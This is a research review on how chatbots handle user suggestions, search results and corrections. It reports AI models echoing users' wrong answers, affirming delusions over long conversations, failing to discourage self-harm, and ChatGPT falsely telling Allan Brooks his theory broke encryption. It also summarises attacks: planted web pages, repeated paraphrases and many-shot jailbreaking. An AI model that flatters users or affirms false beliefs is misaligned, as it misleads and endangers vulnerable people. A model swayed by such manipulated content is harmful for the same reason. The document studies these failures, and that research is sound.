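### How the user's words shape the results

The models that lost the counter-evidence had copied the user's suggestion into their queries. When the user suggested the wrong name, it appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, up from 14% without the suggestion. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%, and for Opus 5 only from 16% to 29%. A keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so a search for "Maren Corvane" favours documents that name her. There are three such documents and each page shows three results, so they can fill the whole page.

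It's therefore unclear how much of this is bias in the model and how much is an ordinary effect of keyword search. Xiao and Yu say they can't separate the two with their data. A commercial search engine covers far more pages and also matches by meaning, so the drop of 40-odd points isn't an estimate of what happens in ChatGPT.

Copying the user's suggestion can also improve accuracy. When the user suggested the right name, accuracy rose for all nine models, by 2 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. A developer who stopped a model from searching for the user's suggestion would lose some of that benefit.

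More sophisticated retrieval doesn't remove the problem. Many systems compare the query's meaning with each document's, and some then use a second model, called a *reranker*, to sort the candidates. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes a "literal bias" in such systems, which favour documents that repeat the query's words over those that give the same information in other words. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks how it stops tumours. Pages that explain how it supposedly works closely match that question, whether or not they are true.

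To measure the effect, the researchers rewrote 3,610 ordinary questions, adding a false belief to two-thirds of them and an irrelevant remark to the rest. With a standard retriever, a small language model answered 45.8% of the original questions correctly and 39.5% of the rewritten ones. Adding a standard reranker changed these figures to 46.1% and 40.9%. The loss of five or six points is modest, although the paper's abstract says the assumption behind ordinary retrieval collapses when users are biased. Some of the loss may also come from the answering model accepting the false belief even when the retrieved documents are good.

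For most of the rewritten questions, the first 100 results included a passage with the right answer. The standard reranker put such a passage first only 36.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues trained another reranker to prefer passages that keep a model answering correctly when the question is biased, and it put a passage with the right answer first 48.3% of the time. Overall accuracy on the rewritten questions rose to 52.6%. But they trained and tested it on the same three kinds of distortion, and real users may be wrong in other ways.

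*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Ganguly, 2026) reports a different result from testing two models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on 100 hard research questions. A hint naming a wrong answer barely affected Qwen3.5's searches, which found 50.4% of the pages marked as containing the answer when there was no hint and 51.4% when there was one. Nemotron also found slightly more with the hint. But the share of replies giving the hint's wrong answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

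One possible reason for the difference is the number of searches. Qwen3.5 ran about 15 searches per question and Nemotron more than eight, while Xiao and Yu allowed eight calls for searching and reading together. A model that tries many queries has more chances to word one differently from the user. But the models, questions and search tools also differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

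### Telling the model to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tried two extra instructions on six of the models, always with the wrong suggestion in place. One was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no extra instruction.

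| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opened it | Seek opposing evidence: correct answers | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
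| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

Adding one sentence to the system message recovered almost all of the 42 points Sol had lost, and about two-thirds of what Luna and Qwen3-Next had lost. This suggests that the GPT models can search for counter-evidence but don't do it unless prompted.

The instruction to read both sides helped less, probably because of its wording. A model can follow it by opening a source for each candidate it has seen, but if its query returned only documents about Maren Corvane, it has seen only one candidate.

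GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points, more than it had lost to the wrong suggestion, though the model opened hardly any more counter-evidence. The instruction must have changed how it handled documents it was already reading. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence under both instructions but became less accurate. Nobody knows why, but it often gave the user's answer even after reading evidence against it, so reading more did not protect it from error. Judging such an instruction by how many opposing pages the model opens would therefore wrongly count MiniMax as a success.

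These tests were exploratory and used selected models, and instructions against agreeing with the user have had uneven effects elsewhere too. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions without a search tool. When the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 5.2 points. Telling the models to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but didn't raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's, and some previously correct answers became "uncertain".

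Developers can also build a search for opposing evidence into the software. *FVA-RAG* (2025) proposes treating the model's first reply as a hypothesis, then retrieving documents that might refute it. In Martin's case, the software might search for "how long does Fermat factorisation take on a 2048-bit key". Nothing he has written would prompt that search, because he has never wondered about speed.

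### Pages the model finds but doesn't open

Models often fail to open the right page even when it appears in the search results. In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, Ganguly placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. Nemotron then opened a document that settled the question in 38% of runs without the wrong hint and 46% with it. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 40% and 36%. In the set of 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages retrieved by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only half a point and the models opened such pages no more often. A developer who measured only retrieval would have reported an improvement. Placing the decisive passage in the model's context helped much more.

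The order of search results also affects which answer a model adopts. Xiao and Yu gave ten models a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They varied whether the right or the wrong document came first, and the models could open both. Putting the wrong document first clearly increased how often nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer, by between 7.6 and 66 points. When Xiao and Yu instead supplied all the relevant documents in full, with no searching, order had a detectable effect on only one model.

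The Claude models that had resisted the user's suggestion were also affected by the order of the search results. Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when the wrong document came first. In 142 of the 200 runs with that order, it never opened the document with the right answer, and it was wrong in 43% of those 142. It was never wrong in the 58 runs where it did open that document.

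Several models declined to choose in most of these runs. That may have been sensible, because each collection contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and a model that had seen only one of each had little basis for choosing.

Earlier searches in a conversation can also make a model less likely to change course. Xiao and Yu filled the context with ten search steps that followed a dead end, then let the model continue. They counted the model as changing course if at least one later search returned mostly documents from the line of inquiry that led to the answer. Qwen3-Next did this in every run with no search history, in 87% of runs after ten steps through irrelevant documents, and in only 23.5% after ten steps down the dead end. Seven other models showed smaller declines, of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax showed none.

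Describing the dead-end work as another assistant's notes made no detectable difference. So if Martin opens a second conversation to get a fresh view but pastes in a summary of the first chatbot's searches, the second chatbot may end up at the same dead end.

### Searching at every turn

Longer conversations give a model more chances to be led by its user's questions. For *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,180 conversations of about 15 questions each on controversial topics such as vaccines, nutrition and climate change. At each turn, the model under test wrote a search query, and the software fetched the top 20 pages from Google. GPT-4o then labelled each reply as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

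| Model | Changes of stance per conversation | Share of sources used before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 80% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.4 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7% |

Over 15 replies, GPT-4o-mini changed its stance at roughly two-thirds of the 14 points where it could have. Its position didn't stay steady even though it received new pages at every turn. But the study had no version without search, so it can't show whether searching made the model more or less stable.

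A change in the model's stance is not always a fault. The researchers designed 30–40% of the questions to ask for counter-evidence, criticise methods, pose hypothetical cases or weigh trade-offs. If a model describes a vaccine's benefits in one answer and then, when asked, gives the strongest evidence against it, the model may appear to have switched sides. Moving from "supportive" to "balanced" also counts as a change, although on a controversial topic it might be an improvement.

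Ratnakar and Raghavendra argue that relying on the same few sources makes models defer to the wording of each question. They cite correlations between reusing sources and both changing stance (0.43) and sounding confident (0.63). Because they tested only three models, these correlations may largely reflect GPT-4o-mini scoring high on all three measures and Gemini scoring low, a difference that could have many causes. They never gave one model more varied sources to see whether its stance changed less.

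Their overall "chameleon score" can't help to settle this, because source re-use is one of its three ingredients:

score = √[(stance changes² + confidence² + source re-use²) ÷ 3]

A model that re-uses sources gets a higher score by definition. The "confidence" figure comes from how certain the judging model sounded about its label, so it doesn't directly measure the confidence of the model under test. The published numbers also don't fit the formula. GPT-4o-mini's averages give a score of about 0.77, but the paper reports 0.51. The counts of stance changes are the most useful part of the study, but they come from models well behind the current ones.

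### How people search

People tend to search in terms that favor what they already believe. This matters when they check a chatbot's claims themselves and when a chatbot searches using their wording. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) covers 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms favored one side. The direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

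Only 8% of that last group reported searching to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out lowered the correlation only to 0.31. Most people were apparently trying to learn something rather than defend a belief, and happened to phrase the question from their own point of view.

The wording of a search changes what people conclude. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their search on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) to 1.39 (nuclear energy). These search terms were more slanted than most people's own, so the differences probably exaggerate what happens in daily life. In a follow-up, people who thought they were seeing results for different terms all received the same balanced results, and their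 beliefs didn't differ, so it was the results that had changed people's minds, not the wording itself.

Replies from the older ChatGPT 3.5 had similar effects. Even though they acknowledged the other side, replies to opposite questions left people's views on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy about half a standard deviation apart.

Encouraging people to correct for their own narrow searches had little effect. Giving them broader results worked better, and according to Scientific American, participants rated these results as just as useful and relevant as ordinary ones. This supports the view that evidence corrects false beliefs. On topics like these, many people will revise a belief if they see the opposing evidence, and software can show it to them. Martin might be less willing to revise his, because his discovery matters more to him than caffeine does to most people.

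Searching can also make people more likely to believe something false when no one has influenced the topic or timing. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some to search online first. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports the main result, that among 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true (a relative increase, not 19 percentage points). Four repeats gave consistent results.

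The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Searching also increased belief in *true* stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. Aslett and colleagues conclude that advice to look things up needs testing before anyone relies on it. When a false story is new, pages that repeat it may appear before pages that refute it, so a chatbot searching the web at that point may also find few refutations.

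### When the pages themselves are wrong

A published correction doesn't reliably fix a chatbot's answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several of the chatbots it asked about fake images and false claims circulating online gave it misinformation, both before and after it had written about the claims. The chatbots may have had little to find before publication, but afterwards at least one page had the right information, and they either didn't retrieve it or answered wrongly despite it. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that even models that can reason and search the web need someone to select good sources for them.

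Some web pages are written to mislead chatbots. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests whether search agents repeat manipulated web content as their own claims or recommendations. In one version, planted pages replace the top three results. Across more than 6,000 cases, the 13 models tested differed in how vulnerable they were. Repetition can also mislead a chatbot. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that several paraphrases of one claim can outweigh more varied evidence, so publishing a false claim in five different wordings may work better than publishing it once.

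In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far convincing fabricated evidence can shift a model's belief in a false claim. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims and then write evidence for them, such as invented expert statements and leaked reports. One instance of the model drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove them. Human experts judged 89.5% of the finished evidence credible. Seven models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

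GPT-5 rated the subtlest false claims 1.94 on average when it saw no evidence. The average was slightly lower, at 1.72, with cruder fabricated evidence from an earlier method, but rose to 3.91 with the polished fabrications. Across all the models, belief in false claims rose by an average of 93%. In 29% of cases, the advice also changed from a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, to a riskier one, such as acting immediately.

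Part of that shift is reasonable. Someone who reads several credible reports of an event and can't check them should become more confident that it happened. The mistake is giving urgent advice based on unverified sources. The researchers also put the fabrications directly into the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often a search would return anything as convincing, or whether a model with search would check them.

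## Whether evidence in the conversation changes what the chatbot says, and for how long

Once Martin pastes the cryptographer's article into his old conversation, his chatbot no longer has to search for evidence. The article explains how many squares an ordinary key requires, but it comes after weeks of messages in which the chatbot endorsed the method. The chatbot may follow the article in its next reply but no longer do so by its tenth. Researchers know a fair amount about the immediate effect of such evidence and very little about how long it lasts.

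### The same passages with and without a wrong answer

The main experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* removed the search step. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) first answered hard research questions from memory. When a model got one wrong, the researchers put its answer into a new conversation as a *wrong prior*, a false answer stated before the evidence arrives. They then gave the model up to 3,000 words of source passages that included the right answer. In a matching run, the model received the same passages in the same order without the wrong prior. The comparison covered 709 questions.

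The prior had several wordings. In one, the chatbot had flatly stated the wrong answer, beginning with "The answer is". In another, the user claimed to be certain of the same answer and asked the chatbot to confirm it.

| Model | Repeated its own confident wrong answer | Change in accuracy, confident wrong answer (points) | Change in accuracy, insistent user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.6% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
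| Qwen3.5 | 2.1% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| gpt-oss | 3.0% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron | 27.5% | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models used the passages almost as well as if they had never made the mistake. The exception was Nemotron, which answered 73.2% of its questions correctly with the passages alone, 57.2% after its own confident mistake and 40.3% when the user insisted on a wrong answer. When the user insisted, it gave the user's wrong answer 49.1% of the time. When the chatbot had presented the wrong answer only as a guess, Nemotron repeated it in 7.5% of replies, so the confidence of the earlier statement mattered a great deal.

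The drop for gpt-oss has a different cause. When the user insisted, it adopted the wrong answer in only 4.7% of replies, but the share in which it declined to answer rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. Of the 67 correct answers it lost, 34 became abstentions and 19 became the user's answer. The user had asked for confirmation, and a model that can't confirm a claim may say so without giving the right answer. The speaker, the wording and the request all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked to confirm. For Martin, "I can't confirm that your method breaks bank encryption" would be an improvement on last week, though he still wouldn't learn why it doesn't.

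### Passages that don't settle the question

These good results depend on passages that contain the answer. With passages on the right topic that lacked it, models that committed to an answer after a confident wrong prior repeated that prior 81.8% of the time. With passages from relevant documents that still didn't name the answer, the figure was 53.2%.

Gemma sensibly declined to answer 383 questions when it had only the on-topic passages. When the conversation also included its own earlier, confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer on 160 of those questions instead of declining.

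An article that describes Fermat's method but leaves out the speed would be a passage of this kind. It would add text to Martin's conversation and make the chatbot look better informed, but it would contain nothing to compete with the chatbot's old claim.

### Listing the page and supplying the text

The researchers also gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and tried to help them in two ways, on about 25 questions each. They either put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results or put the decisive passage in the system message. The first method helped much less because the models often didn't open the page.

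| Comparison | Change in accuracy, Qwen3.5 (points) | Change in accuracy, Nemotron (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right page listed first, against unaided search | +22.0 | +10.0 |
| Decisive passage supplied, against right page listed first | +34.7 | +18.0 |
| Decisive passage supplied, against a neutral passage supplied | +51.0 | +22.4 |

There were so few questions that Nemotron's gain from having the page listed could be due to chance. The gains of 51.0 and 22.4 points over a neutral passage are clearer, and they show that not just any extra text would have helped.

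Nemotron should have gained more, because it answered correctly 89% of the time when given the same passages and no search tool. With the tool, it answered correctly in only 21 of 51 runs. In 19 of the others, it kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit and returned no answer, although the decisive passage had been in its context from the start. The scoring program also rejected four correct answers because of their formatting. Qwen3.5 roughly halved its searching when it had the passage and was right in 44 of 50 runs. A developer who inserts a fact-check into a chatbot that can also search therefore needs to test whether the chatbot stops searching and answers.

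These results support the view that evidence corrects false beliefs within a single reply, at least for the chatbot's own statements. In most of the models tested, a clear passage that answered the question overcame one earlier mistake. But the mistake was only one sentence long, and the test ended with the answer, so it did not measure whether the correction lasted.

### When the user keeps going

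People in escalating conversations don't stop after one correction. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models were given the same false statement repeatedly. Each model affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of its responses. Those rates are low, but some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the statement from one exchange to the next. A test of only one reply could easily miss that such a model sometimes accepts the statement.

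Kartikay Luthra looked at what happens after a chatbot has begun to push back. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Luthra had AI models talk with simulated users who made delusional claims. Most of the tests used Claude Haiku 5.5, with some on DeepSeek and Qwen models. Luthra tried three ways of interrupting the agreement:

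- telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest
- telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident
- asking it to assess itself partway through the conversation

Each led the models to push back explicitly, but each time they drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns, once the simulated user returned to the original subject.

The models had the knowledge to object. When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the model criticised them correctly. Stating that the user was a senior figure had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional content, though Luthra tested both on only one model with small samples.

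Luthra's best explanation, an untested hypothesis, is that a model bases each reply partly on its own earlier validating messages, which a brief correction can't outweigh. An eager user might also account for some of the difference, because a claim shown on its own comes without a person who wants help with it. Rerunning the same conversation with the chatbot's earlier replies rewritten to be neutral would separate the two explanations.

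Some research on attacks against chatbots makes Luthra's explanation plausible. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, point to a technique called many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the context with examples of a model doing something it would normally refuse to do. More examples make the model more likely to do it. Martin isn't attacking the chatbot, but his conversation also contains dozens of examples of it agreeing with him.

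If this is right, a chatbot stops following a correction for a different reason than a person, who may forget it. When Luthra's models drifted back, the instruction to be honest was presumably still in the context, but surrounded by more and more other text. Reminding the chatbot of a correction might therefore help less than stopping it from producing new endorsements.

None of the three interruptions brought in outside evidence, however. They changed what the model was trying to do, but not the facts available to it. The effect of a specific fact might last longer, since a chatbot that has written "a number about 300 digits long" would have to ignore or contradict that number to go back to endorsing the letter. But it might instead explain the number away, as the chatbots in the Stanford logs did, and Luthra's results don't show which would happen.

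### How long earlier endorsements keep their effect

The Stanford model of mutual influence gives a rough idea of how long a correction would have to hold. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, a single delusional message lost half its influence on the chatbot within about 2.5 replies, but accumulated influence lasted far longer. High accumulated influence still predicted high influence 17 chatbot messages later. For the user's influence on the chatbot, this link disappeared after four messages.

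In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this accumulated self-influence added more than 2.0 to the log-odds of endorsing a delusion, multiplying the odds by at least 7.4. The published estimates allow a simple calculation of how fast this influence would fade if the chatbot stopped endorsing delusions. The calculation assumes a typical chatbot from the logs, a starting influence of exactly 2.0 on the log-odds, and no influence from the user.

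| Replies since the chatbot's last endorsement | Push remaining (log-odds) | Chance that the next reply endorses a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8% |
| No push at all | 0 | 7% |

By these figures, if a chatbot held its position for five to ten replies, its own earlier messages would lose most of their influence on it. Luthra's models abandoned their positions within a few turns, when the risk is highest according to the table.

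The calculation is optimistic because Martin will keep writing. For a turn or two, a user's delusional message influences the chatbot much more than the chatbot's own earlier messages do. If Martin asks about the letter again three replies after the correction, his message adds to the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier messages. If the chatbot then agrees with him, that influence starts to build up again.

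It may also be pessimistic. Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements and left the effect of refusals and corrections to future work. Their model doesn't distinguish a chatbot that retracts its claim from one that changes the subject. Once a chatbot has written that it was wrong, its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier messages could help, because those messages now include the retraction. The researchers call self-consistency a double-edged sword, and they want tests of whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, since most existing tests check only whether it avoids giving one.

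### Longer histories can make a model worse

*DelusionEval* also tests only the next reply. It gives other models 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from real delusional conversations, and a separate model grades the replies.

Newer models didn't reliably do better than older ones on the four behaviours the researchers group as delusional, such as endorsing a delusion. GPT-5.4 showed these behaviours in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o, but Grok 4.20, also recent, showed them in about 70%. Larger models weren't reliably better either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1%, did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. One Qwen model's reasoning helps explain why, since it often justified the model's replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role play. A fact-check may have little effect on a model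 that treats the conversation as fiction.

The researchers then added more of the original conversation before each excerpt. For GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. There was no detectable change in flattery.

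The four-point rise remained after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier chatbot messages had shown the same kind of behaviour. This complicates Luthra's explanation. Earlier endorsements may well make new ones more likely, but the length of the conversation seems to have a separate effect, perhaps because the user's messages also build up a picture of the world that the model's replies then reflect. If so, deleting or rewriting the chatbot's old endorsements would solve only part of the problem.

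*DelusionEval* can't show whether a good reply has any lasting effect. After grading each reply, the software discards it and goes back to the original transcript, so the model next reads what the original chatbot wrote. Every good reply is therefore a first correction, and the test doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after it.

### Some models became more careful

Nicholls and colleagues found that a long delusional history made some models safer. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with an early version of GPT-5. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed it was becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence. The team gave this history to five other models as if it were their own. Each model answered a set of worrying messages with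 none of the history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on harmful behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and protective ones, such as challenging it.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were safer with history than without it. Claude's average safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47. GPT-5.2's rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns and then stayed about the same.

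The safer models used the conversation history as evidence about Lee. GPT-5.2 quoted his earlier statement that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was certain of, and called it a red flag. It also apologised for not redirecting him sooner, though a different model had written the earlier replies. Martin's chatbot should do something similar. The response shows that a model can read a hundred turns of agreement presented as its own and still reject them.

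Gemini usually tried to protect Lee while staying within his story. When he hinted at suicide as a way out of the simulation, it argued that destroying the "hardware" would take him offline. This objection left his belief in the simulation intact, and it could persuade him only if he accepted Gemini's account of the rules. Yet when the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked Gemini to assess it, Gemini said that it had reinforced and systematised the delusions. Luthra found the same split in a different model, where the conversation also kept knowledge the model had out of its replies.

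GPT-5.2 also changed how it handled evidence. With no history, it rejected the simulation idea but offered Lee perceptual tests that were supposed to disprove it. Nicholls and colleagues count this as a weakness, because someone committed to the idea could make any result fit it. After 50 turns, GPT-5.2 refused to design such tests. A man looking for glitches can read almost anything into a flicker at the edge of his vision. Martin has less room to reinterpret a count of squares, particularly if he writes down his prediction first.

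With more history, GPT-5.2 became safer in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, while its successor, GPT-5.4, became less safe in *DelusionEval*. The studies' different starting points may partly explain this apparent contradiction. Nicholls and colleagues started from an empty conversation, so the first 50 turns gave the models their first clear signs that Lee was unwell. In *DelusionEval*, the models often had part of the excerpt before the researchers added any history. Early context may help a careful model recognise the problem, and hundreds of further messages may then weaken its resistance. Claude's slight decline in safety between 50 and 116 turns would fit this explanation, but that study had only one response for each combination of model, message and history. The two studies also used different conversations and graders, so this remains a guess.

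The effect of a long history is harder to predict in Martin's case. Lee's messages contained symptoms that a model trained on mental health risks could recognise, whereas Martin's contain algebra, a few late nights and a letter to a bank. Even with all of that in the history, a model that becomes careful when it detects illness might treat him as a keen amateur who needs help with his prose.

### Instructions that add no facts

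If the chatbot can already identify Fermat's method as too slow, changing how it behaves may help as much as giving it an article. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that instructions against excessive agreement, which require no search or source, cut confirmation of delusions by 73.8% in simulated conversations. Because the users were simulated, the result doesn't show whether a real user would have changed his mind.

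Other results point to the same conclusion with less certainty. The most successful prompt Aquilina and colleagues tested, which had the model look for a delusion and write itself advice, also contained no facts about the user's claim. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic grounding, a safety-minded persona given at the start, and no intervention over 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. On a scale from −1 to 4 for confirming unsupported beliefs, the chatbot scored 0.55 points lower with periodic grounding than with no intervention. The difference between grounding and the persona was 0.03 points, which could easily be chance.

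Repeating the grounding step showed no advantage over setting the tone once. But nine simulated users are too few to rule out an advantage, and 12 turns may be too short for a one-time instruction to wear off. The AI judges also gave each conversation a single score, so the scores don't show whether the chatbot's resistance weakened between grounding steps.

An instruction can get a model to use knowledge it already has, as in Luthra's isolated critiques, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A chatbot told to disagree more, with nothing to check against, may also start rejecting true claims, and much of what Martin says about his pattern is true. Evidence lets the chatbot identify which part to reject. The obvious next step is to combine the two, with the article in the context and an instruction in the system message to judge the claim on the article alone.

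### The missing experiment

Each of these studies has some of what a proper test would need.

| Study | Long validating history | Outside evidence added | Follows the chatbot's own replies over many turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* | No, one wrong answer | Yes | No |
| Luthra | No, a few turns | No | For a few turns |
| *DelusionEval* | Yes, from real users | No | No |
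| Nicholls and colleagues | Yes, 116 turns | No | No |

Nobody has put real evidence into a conversation after a long run of validation and then followed the chatbot for many turns. An experiment could start from histories like those in *DelusionEval*, limited to checkable beliefs. At the same point in each, the software would insert a decisive passage, an inconclusive passage of the same length, an instruction not to agree, both the decisive passage and the instruction, or nothing. The conversation would continue for 50 turns, with each new reply staying in the context and the user returning to the subject as Martin would. Graders would record whether each reply was accurate and, after the first lapse, whether the chatbot recovered without help.

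A second set of runs should start from the same belief without the weeks of agreement. If the evidence affected the chatbot's answers for equally long in both sets, the earlier agreement would matter less than assumed in the case for absorption. If the effect lasted 50 turns in a new conversation but four in an old one, the advice to Martin would be to start a new chat.

The user is the hardest part to get right. Mehta and colleagues note that it would be unethical to induce long delusional episodes in people for an experiment, and that simulated users carry their designers' assumptions about how beliefs change. Any correction would look durable if a simulated Martin gave up as soon as he saw a number, and useless if he never gave up. They suggest training the simulated users on real conversations of this kind, but the available logs contain few examples of someone letting the matter drop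 after reading a good objection.

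## Whether a separate fact-checker does better than the chatbot's own search

For a correction to reach Martin through his usual chatbot, that chatbot has to look for it, choose it and stand by it. If the harm comes from a flattering chatbot choosing the evidence, the obvious remedy is to have a second chatbot, a verification tool or a person choose it instead, as long as the choice doesn't depend on what Martin hopes to hear.

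### Evidence made to fit a hypothesis

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) give a proof that supports this remedy. They imagine a person who has seen some data and reasons by Bayes' rule. She picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely she thinks each one is, and tells it to a chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores her hypothesis and gives her data from the real world, so after enough rounds she settles on the truth, or on whichever of her hypotheses comes closest to it. A sycophantic chatbot gives her the kind of data she would see if her hypothesis were true, and she treats this as independent evidence.

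Let S(d₁) be the chance that the sycophantic chatbot gives her the data d₁, taking into account every hypothesis she might have voiced:

S(d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀)

Bayes' rule divides by this same sum when she updates her belief, so the two cancel in the average over everything the chatbot might return:

average new belief in h = Σ S(d₁) × [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ S(d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The conversation leaves users' average belief unchanged, but each user grows more certain. Suppose 100 people each give the truth a 20% chance and keep talking to such a chatbot. The proof implies that about 20 will end up nearly certain of the truth and about 80 nearly certain of something false. If they consulted an impartial source instead, all 100 would end up believing the truth.

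Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a number game based on one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The AI model GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If a player guessed "goes up by two", a confirming AI might show 8-10-12, while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the real rule, so the AI misled players only through its choice of sequences.

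| How the AI chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players using the default chatbot, which had no instruction to flatter them, did about as badly as players whose AI was set up to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, whose AI praised the players' thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

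Random sequences worked about twice as well as deliberately contrary ones. The contrary AI probably did worse because it still built its examples around the player's guess. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps", while a random sequence such as 40-12-86 rules out both. If so, a fact-checker shouldn't simply argue the opposite of whatever the user believes.

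The comparisons with random sequences were exploratory, and 16.1% of players in the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. The game took about five minutes, and players had nothing at stake. The researchers could write an impartial list because they already knew the rule, whereas a real fact-checker first has to find out what is true.

### Allan Brooks asks a second chatbot

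In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, he spent about 300 hours with the chatbot developing a theory of numbers that change over time. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. It claimed that the theory had broken standard encryption and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, among others.

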